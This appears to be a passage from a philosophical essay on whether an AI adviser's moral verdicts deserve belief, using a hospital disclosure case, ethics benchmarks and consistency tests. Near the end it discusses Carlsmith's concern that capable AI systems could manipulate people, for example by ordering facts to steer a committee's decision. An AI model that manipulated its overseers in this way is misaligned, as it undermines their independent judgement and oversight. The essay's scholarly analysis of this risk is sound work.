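In the second study, participants also trusted both human and AI advisers less when the advice was utilitarian, favouring the greatest overall benefit (β = 0.42). In two smaller studies, with 189 and 377 people, participants were not told which advisers were human. In the larger of these, 48.5% of participants picked the adviser that always gave the utilitarian answer as the most likely to be an AI, and participants most trusted the adviser that always refused to sacrifice anyone.

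An AI system with surprising moral views would therefore probably get poor ratings. But Landes and colleagues found that people follow advisers they rate badly, so such ratings don't reliably predict what people will do. And if people did ignore good advice, that would at most be a reason to let the system act without them, which does not require anyone to believe its verdicts.

### Practice and commitment

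Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman argue in *AI and Phronesis* that handing decisions over threatens practical wisdom, which Aristotle called phronesis. Someone with phronesis notices which features of a situation matter and gives each its proper weight. People keep this ability only by using it, and a judge who follows sentencing guidelines uses it less, as does a personnel manager whose software screens the applicants. Aristotle thought that a human life goes well through the exercise of reason. If so, people who left their decisions to software would lose something valuable even if the software never made a mistake.

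The obvious objection is that bad judgement harms other people. If software would treat defendants more fairly, it seems self-indulgent for a judge to keep deciding cases for the practice. Eisikovits and Feldman take this objection seriously but reply that people do not value outcomes alone, and that losing practice in some areas may weaken judgement in all of them.

As a compromise, the committee could reach its own view before reading the adviser's. The members could then examine any disagreement, and give the adviser's view more weight where the adviser was clearly better placed to judge than they were. This would take longer, but they would stay in practice and might learn from the disagreements. A committee that can work like this does not need the adviser's verdict. The worry about phronesis gives it a reason to avoid becoming dependent on the adviser, but doesn't show that the verdict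 is false.

For some choices there may be no correct verdict for an adviser to give. Kozlovski (2023), in *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?*, applies the philosopher Ruth Chang's account of hard choices to AI. Someone is choosing between careers in music and accountancy, and neither seems better overall. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $500 a year for the accountant would make accountancy the better choice. It doesn't seem to, so they are not equal either. Chang calls such options "on a par". To choose rationally between them, the person must commit to something, such as putting music before financial security, and her commitment gives her a new reason. Kozlovski concludes that if she let an AI system choose, she would give up the power to shape who she is.

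The $500 example is not conclusive, because someone who was merely unsure which career was better might also be unmoved by such a small sum. But if telling the patient and keeping quiet are on a par, an adviser that says one is better is wrong, however much the committee depends on it. A good adviser could still help by telling the committee that the two options are on a par. Kozlovski neglects this possibility when he claims that anyone who expects AI to surpass human decision-making must assume that one option is always better than, worse than or equal to another. The idea of commitment also fits the committee less well than it fits the musician, because the committee would be making a commitment about someone else's last months, which is presumably the patient's to make.

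### A verdict, but which one?

Suppose premise 1 is true after all. The committee has to settle disclosure cases, could not rationally stop doing so, and needs the adviser's verdicts to do it.

The members' need for an answer is still no reason to choose "tell him" over silence. Drivers also need a rule about which side of the road to use, and their need is no reason to choose left over right. But whichever rule they all adopt becomes the right one to follow, whereas the committee cannot make an answer about the patient right by adopting it.

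A defender's best reply is that belief in electrons also required a further premise, which physicists get by looking at their best explanations. The committee could similarly look at the adviser's output to learn which verdict it needs. But physicists accept explanations that mention electrons because these account for the observations better than their rivals do, whereas the committee would accept "Tell him" only because the adviser produced it. The defender would have to add that the adviser tends to produce the better answer, which would make the argument depend on the adviser's reliability.

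### Two hospitals with opposite verdicts

The same problem arises for the two hospitals whose equally indispensable advisers gave opposite verdicts about similar patients. The argument implies that both committees are justified in believing their advisers.

This is not absurd in itself, because justified beliefs can be false. Two doctors can be justified in making contradictory diagnoses if a faulty test has misled one of them, and a defender may say that one of the committees is unlucky in the same way. But the comparison fails once the committees hear about each other. The doctors can repeat their tests and ask which is more accurate. If the committees have nothing to go on but how much they need their advisers, each is in exactly the same position as the other, so neither has any reason to think that the other is the unlucky one.

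Evidence of accuracy would also tell us how often to expect such conflicts. Suppose that each adviser answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability r, and that their errors are independent. The probability that two of them disagree is

2r(1 − r)

If r is 0.8, the two advisers disagree in 32% of cases, and if r is 0.95, they disagree in 9.5%. Frequent disagreement is therefore evidence that the advisers are not very accurate. These rates do not depend on how much the committees need advice. When the advisers disagree, at most one committee ends up with a true belief, so if need justified the committees' beliefs, at most half of the beliefs it justified in these cases would be true.

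A defender could restrict the argument to verdicts on which the leading advisers agree. Bentham's Bulldog suggests a similar rule to stop companies from using their own models to promote their narrow interests. Under that rule, governments might hand over power only if models from several companies converged on a plan. But the restricted argument would not help the committees in disputed cases, where they most want help. Even where advisers agree, support for their verdicts would come from the advisers' accuracy and independence, not from anyone's need for them.

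The modest version of the argument would be safer. Conflict between advisers does not undermine it, since both committees assume that some answers are better than others. But this version does not support belief in anything that either adviser says.

### Needing the adviser because of it

A committee can also come to need its adviser by relying on it. Suppose the members could handle disclosure cases well when the hospital bought the system. Over the next ten years they stop discussing these cases, the experienced members retire, and their replacements never learn how to decide one. The committee now can't manage without the adviser, which is no more accurate than when the hospital bought it. If needing the adviser justified believing its judgements, the committee would have become justified in believing them by losing its own ability to decide these cases.

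Landes and colleagues share the worry that reliance on AI will make people less competent, but their experiments did not follow anyone long enough to measure this. Eisikovits and Feldman's argument is philosophical. The objection does not depend on how often such a decline occurs, because it would be just as strange if only one committee gained a justification this way.

A defender can fairly reply that people who lose a skill should defer more. In the earlier example, a committee weighed its own judgement against the adviser's, and its credence in the adviser's answer was about 0.63 when the two conflicted. If the members' judgement declines until it is no better than guessing, that credence should rise to 0.8, so they should trust the adviser more in these cases. But when the two agree, their credence should fall from 0.90 to 0.8, because the adviser's verdict is no stronger as evidence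 than before and their own judgement no longer adds any. They also can no longer use agreement or disagreement with the adviser to tell clear cases from doubtful ones, which matters when the stakes are high.

The defender might instead say that need justifies belief only when people have not brought it on themselves. This would exclude the members who let their skills decline, but not a doctor who joins the committee in the eleventh year. She needs the adviser as much as her colleagues do, through no fault of her own, but being blameless gives her no evidence about whether the patient must be told. She is also less able to find out how good the adviser is, because the original members could at least compare its verdicts with judgements they had reached without it.

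## What tests show about the reliability of AI normative judgement

A doctor who joins the committee too late to compare the adviser's verdicts with her own might look for published tests instead. AI developers routinely test their systems on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. Arithmetic benchmarks have undisputed answer keys. If ethics benchmarks did too, the committee could replace the invented figures of 0.8 and 0.2 in its calculations with measured ones.

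### Who writes the answer key?

LaCroix and Luccioni argue in *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (2025) that it is impossible to benchmark how ethical an AI system is. Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game about driverless cars that are bound to crash. Players choose whom the car should spare, such as passengers or pedestrians, or the young or the old. Researchers could score an AI system by how closely its choices match the players' choices, but a high score would show only that the system agrees with the players. LaCroix and Luccioni add that philosophers design such dilemmas to bring out conflicts between moral theories, so it is a mistake to use them as test questions with right answers.

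LaCroix and Luccioni also object that anyone who claims to measure whether a system's answers are ethical assumes moral realism. If error theory is true, there are no moral facts for an answer key to record, and if non-cognitivism is true, the key records only attitudes. They don't claim that realism is false, only that benchmark designers take a contested view for granted. They consider the reply that a computer can learn to recognise unicorns although none exist, and answer that pictures of unicorns do exist and the computer can be right about those. Without moral facts, an answer key could still be right about social conventions, but the designers say they are measuring something else.

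This objection doesn't show that measurement is impossible. An answer key requires only that some answers be better than others, and many philosophers who reject mind-independent moral facts accept that much. The more serious difficulty is that fallible people write the key, and it remains even if realism is true. Suppose the key is right in a proportion k of yes-or-no cases, the adviser is right in a proportion r, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the adviser's score is

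rk + (1 − r)(1 − k)

An adviser that is right 95% of the time scores 77% against an answer key that is right 80% of the time, and so does an adviser that is right 80% of the time against a key that is right 95% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the score alone whether the adviser is better or worse than its examiners. An adviser that copied the examiners who wrote the 80% key, mistakes included, would score 100% against that key while being right 80% of the time.

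Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about mathematics in *Discerning What Matters*. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would be bad at mathematics, because it would reproduce their errors, such as the belief that division always makes numbers smaller. We can detect these errors because we can prove the right answer. In ethics, the nearest substitute for proof is to examine how a system reasons.

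LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that a system in use will encounter rare situations that no test included, and that its mistakes there may do real harm. They think this argument holds even if there are moral facts. Medical software also encounters untested situations where its mistakes may do harm, and nobody concludes that we can't measure how well it works. But the problem does limit what the doctor can infer, because a good score on common dilemmas is weak evidence that the system will judge an unusual patient's case well.

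### What researchers measure instead

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that tested the moral competence of language models between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 52 measured agreement between models' judgements and a reference standard, such as the opinions of crowd workers or experts. Twenty-eight tested whether a model's judgements were consistent, and 27 assessed the quality of its reasoning. Only three tested whether a model could tell that it needed more information, and none checked whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that had produced its verdict.

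Nearly all the papers also tested the model on short scenarios in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts. Snoswell and colleagues compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. The hospital's adviser might have to find one nurse's note about the patient's wishes in two hundred pages of records, and a good score on these scenarios would not show that it could.

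Snoswell and colleagues doubt that answers to most hard moral questions can be marked right or wrong, because reasonable people disagree about them. Following Rawls, they suggest asking whether a system is reasonable. A reasonable system reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes only understandable mistakes. This is a sensible standard for deciding which systems to sell to the public, but it is less useful to the committee. If telling the patient and keeping quiet are both acceptable, an adviser that favours either one can pass, so passing gives the committee no reason to think that the adviser's verdict is the right one.

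Kilov and colleagues tried to test reasoning directly. They gave 12 scenarios from published work to six language models and 22 members of the public. Respondents had to identify the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what else they would want to know. The researchers picked the best human answer to each scenario, and 590 judges then compared pairs of answers. No model did significantly worse than the human answers on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four.

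The differences were modest. GPT-4o's largest advantage, in identifying relevant features, was a coefficient of 0.33 on a log-odds scale, which means judges would prefer its answer to the human one about 58% of the time. The study measured how good the reasons seemed to ordinary readers, which is evidence about their quality. But Lazar concedes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, an essay on his group's research, that irrelevant factors such as length and style often sway such readers.

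In a second experiment, Kilov and colleagues wrote new scenarios and hid the relevant features among irrelevant details. Several models now did significantly worse than people at identifying them. All six models date from 2024 or early 2025, and Lazar reports that later results are better. His group generated 1,000 cases and added distractions, such as irrelevant details or a surrounding chat. The models they tested identified much the same features with and without the distractions. Lazar thinks that, for short written cases, the problem "basically seems solved", though he allows that the test may be too easy. The test also measures consistency more than accuracy, since a model that overlooked a patient's wishes both with and without the distractions would pass.

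### Models that write the marking scheme

The most optimistic recent study re-examines MoReBench, a benchmark that Handoko, Siegel and Lee (2026) present as a test of both how models reason and what they conclude. Philosophers wrote 10 to 30 criteria for a good analysis of each dilemma. A model then writes an analysis, and an automated judge decides which criteria it meets. Strong models met about 60–75% of them. But no philosophers took the same test, so nobody knows whether a score of 70% is poor or excellent.

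Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, instead asked models to write the criteria, as the philosophers had done. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, three leading models' criteria covered between 83.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 89.0% (Claude Opus 4.6) of what the philosophers had included. The same models' analyses had scored about 70%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the models could identify the considerations that mattered and had left some out of their analyses because they weren't asked for a complete list.

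Zhu and Lazar also argue that many of the philosophers' criteria were badly written. MoReBench's instructions required criteria that most good answers would meet, but some criteria demanded a particular line of argument or combined several points. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 propose more general versions and Gemini 3.1 Pro review them, and this process changed 5,043 of the 11,450 criteria. With the revised criteria, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

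There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, covered 85.7% of the philosophers' content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, although its own analyses scored only 54.1%. The test may therefore mainly reward listing considerations that arise in almost any dilemma, such as honesty and the interests of everyone affected. Rewriting specific criteria as general ones was also bound to raise scores, because general criteria are easier to meet. Zhu and Lazar can reply that the original criteria broke the benchmark's own rules, but they relied on two of the models they were testing to decide which criteria did so.

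Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only one side had raised in the 100 dilemmas where the philosophers seemed to have most to add. The models' criteria contained 5,748 such points and the philosophers' contained 2,542. However, much of the models' surplus was advice about how to reason, such as connecting reasons to a conclusion or presenting the dilemma fairly. The philosophers had slightly more such points about consequences, harms and benefits, with 917 to the models' 878. Zhu and Lazar acknowledge that some of the models' extra points may not count as moral considerations.

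Zhu and Lazar's main finding is about agreement with experts on which considerations matter, which is more informative than agreement with Reddit users about who was in the wrong. But everyone on the hospital committee could agree that the patient's unfinished affairs and the family's distress both matter, and still disagree about whether to tell him. The committee finds it hard to get from weighing the considerations to a recommendation, and Zhu and Lazar say their method cannot fully test whether a model's recommendation follows from its weighing.

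Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Ethical Alignment*, look more closely at that step. On their account, a moral assistant should list the available actions, predict the consequences of each, and work out what abstract values require in the case at hand. They write this last task as a function:

ψ(q, v) = p

Here q is the situation, v is a value and p is a precept that applies the value to the situation. If v is honesty, p might be "answer truthfully if he asks". The assistant then checks the consequences of each action against its precepts. Galatolo and colleagues built a benchmark on this framework and tested popular open models, but no closed ones. Results varied considerably, and the models had particular trouble with abductive reasoning, which infers a plausible hypothesis that the premises don't guarantee.

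This benchmark measures the quality of reasons, but good reasoning can still lead to the wrong verdict. Honesty might instead require doctors to correct any false belief a patient has about his illness, even if he doesn't ask. Someone has to decide which precept is right and whether honesty matters more than the family's wishes. Galatolo and colleagues would accept this, because they want an assistant that helps people deliberate, and they say it need not be sure which action is right. A good score on their benchmark would therefore be a reason to read the adviser's arguments, but not yet to believe its verdict.

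In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (2026), Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues consider whether tests could support belief in an AI's verdicts on new cases. They distinguish moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers, from moral competence. A pupil who has memorised the multiplication tables up to twelve times twelve can answer any question they cover, but must know how to multiply to get later questions right. UAB, the university of one of the paper's authors, quotes its claim that proof of competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". Haas and colleagues call for tests that try to disprove competence as well as tests that try to confirm it.

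That is the right kind of evidence to look for, because the committee needs help with cases that no benchmark contains. But the comparison with multiplication works only if we can recognise competent moral reasoning. A teacher can check a pupil's method because she knows how to multiply. Haas and colleagues name moral pluralism as one of the main obstacles to testing, and people with different moral views may also disagree about what counts as competent.

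### Catching contradictions without an answer key

Consistency tests avoid some of these problems. Suppose the committee submits 100 disclosure cases twice, changing only the patient's surname, and the adviser reverses its verdict in 30 of them. If each case has one right answer and the surname makes no difference to it, one verdict in each of those 30 pairs must be wrong. At least 30 of the 200 verdicts are therefore wrong, and the adviser's accuracy is at most 85%. In general, if it reverses its verdict in a proportion d of such pairs, its accuracy cannot exceed

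1 − d/2

There is no corresponding minimum, because an adviser whose answers never change could be wrong every time. The test also requires a moral judgement about which changes are irrelevant. That judgement is easy for surnames, but the committee might disagree about whether it matters that the patient comes from a community where families usually receive such news first.

Zhu and Lazar cite a study by Shaw and colleagues in which incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. This is compatible with Lazar's finding that distractions hardly affected which features models identified, because a model may identify the same features with and without the added details but weigh them differently.

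Lazar describes a subtler test of whether a model's preferences fit together. His group wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven statements in which some desirable or undesirable feature gradually changed. The models put the seven statements in the expected order about 97% of the time. The researchers then asked the models to choose between each statement and 30 unrelated ones. A coherent model should choose a statement at least as often as the ones below it on the ladder. Similarly, an adviser that counts a patient's unfinished affairs as a reason for disclosure should not become less inclined to recommend disclosure when the patient has more of them. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for coherence, and a base model, which had not had the later stages of training, scored 10%. Lazar suspects that models are least coherent on subjects remote from that later training, but his group has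 not yet tested this.

### From questions we can check to questions we can't

If nobody can check the adviser's ethics directly, the doctor might test it on diagnosis and forecasting, and trust its moral judgement if it does well. People sometimes reason this way about colleagues. Bentham's Bulldog defends a much more ambitious version in *Can AI do philosophy?* He thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions. The committee can't use this figure in its calculations, because it is an undated estimate of what is possible, not the chance that an existing adviser is right. He thinks current models do philosophy better than most undergraduates but worse than doctoral students.

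One of his arguments is that people already know things they cannot check. For example, he knows that no leprechaun appeared in his bedroom two minutes ago, made soup and vanished. He also thinks that philosophers have learned some difficult truths, although evolution selected for reproduction, not philosophical insight. If general intelligence gave us this knowledge as a by-product, it might do the same for machines, especially if people deliberately train them to reason well.

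The leprechaun example supports less than he needs. We reject the leprechaun story because it is needlessly complicated and conflicts with what we already know, and scientists reject bad theories on the same grounds. This shows that scientific methods apply to some questions we cannot check, but not that they apply to the question of what the committee owes a dying man.

Bentham's Bulldog credits his most promising plan to Carl Shulman. Developers would train several superintelligent systems with different "epistemic constitutions", or general approaches to forming beliefs. One might rely on intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories. The developers would then test which systems did best in fields where people can check the answers, such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. Finally, they would ask the best systems moral questions and trust their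 answers.

Bentham's Bulldog recognises that the right way to reason may be different where nobody can check the answers. In Harman's example, a surgeon could save five patients by cutting up a healthy man. A system that excels at physics may have learned to distrust intuitions about particular cases, since people's intuitions about falling bodies misled them for centuries. It might then dismiss our horror at killing the man as a similar illusion and accept a simple theory on which the surgeon should operate. Another system might treat the horror as evidence that any acceptable moral theory has to fit. Moral philosophers disagree about which approach is right, and the systems' records in physics would not settle the question.

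Bentham's Bulldog suggests combining the views of several successful systems and giving the most trust to answers on which different methods converge. That would be better than relying on one system. But if the developers chose all the systems for their success in the same checkable fields, the systems might share a bias that is harmless in those fields but serious in ethics.

In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025), Matthieu Queloz gives a reason to expect ethics to be different. Part of the optimism about language models rests on the idea that truths fit together. A model that has learned most of the facts about a river can fill in missing ones and correct mistakes, because facts about its source, course and tributaries constrain one another. Queloz argues that normative truths are largely unsystematic, which makes it much harder for a model to fill gaps and correct mistakes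 in this way. Knowing that doctors should tell one patient the truth might not settle what they should tell the next, because other values may conflict in that patient's circumstances. He concludes that the less models can rely on truths fitting together, the less people can rely on models to deliberate for them.

This argument depends on a disputed view of ethics. Utilitarians think a single principle ties all moral truths together, and would expect a good reasoner to benefit from that. But if Queloz is right, the argument also affects how much coherence should count in an adviser's favour. Lazar values coherence partly because it makes a system's behaviour in unfamiliar cases easier to predict, and that remains a good reason to want it. In an unsystematic domain, though, a system might become more coherent by ignoring real conflicts between values, and so become less accurate.

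In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith doubts that there is always an objectively correct way to extend moral concepts to new cases. He therefore asks whether AI systems will do philosophy in ways that humans would endorse on reflection. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, expects sufficiently advanced systems to be capable of this. He worries mainly about whether they will be disposed to do it, since a system could know exactly how we would extend our ideas about honesty and still reason in some other way.

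If the adviser's task is to work out what we would endorse on reflection, the committee can't check its answers directly. It can observe what its members think after the reflection they have time for, but not what they would think after ideal reflection. This is a problem for Bentham's Bulldog's suggestion that such answers are easier to check because what we would care about in other circumstances is verifiable. Carlsmith notes that forecasters can practise on short-term predictions and learn from the results, whereas we never get that kind of feedback in ethics. We can see opinion change and consensus form, but that doesn't show the consensus is right.

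### Being convinced

Bentham's Bulldog has another plan, in which human philosophers would train an AI system by grading its philosophy, and each generation of systems would then grade the next. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can produce, and the plan depends on this ability. The committee relies on the same ability when it finds the adviser's arguments convincing and concludes that the verdict is probably right.

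The more often the adviser would have convinced the committee of something false, the weaker the committee's conviction is as evidence that the adviser is right. Suppose a colleague convinces the members 60% of the time when he is right and 20% of the time when he is wrong. If they began with a credence of 0.5 in his claim, being convinced should raise it to 0.75. If the adviser argues so well that it convinces them 95% of the time when it is right and 90% of the time when it is wrong, being convinced should raise their credence from 0.5 to only about 0.51. Yet the members may feel equally sure in both cases, or surer after hearing from the adviser.

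Carlsmith expects highly capable systems to become far better at predicting and controlling how people respond to them. Such a system might predict that describing the patient's unfinished affairs first would lead the committee to favour disclosure, while beginning with the family would lead it to favour silence. The system would have to present the case in some order, so to avoid manipulating the committee it would need to judge which order was fair. Carlsmith thinks our understanding of manipulation is too undeveloped to settle many cases like this.

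Arguments still have some value. In the experiments by Landes and colleagues, ridiculous reasons seemed to push people away from the advice, so readers notice some bad arguments. The members can also look for objections themselves or show the argument to someone who disagrees. These checks are most useful when the members can follow every step of the argument.

The committee could also test how easily the adviser can persuade its members. It could ask the adviser to make the best case for telling the patient and the best case for keeping quiet, and give each case to a different half of the members. If both halves are convinced, their conviction is little evidence of which answer is right. If only the case for disclosure convinces its readers, that is some evidence for disclosure, though most members may already have leaned that way.
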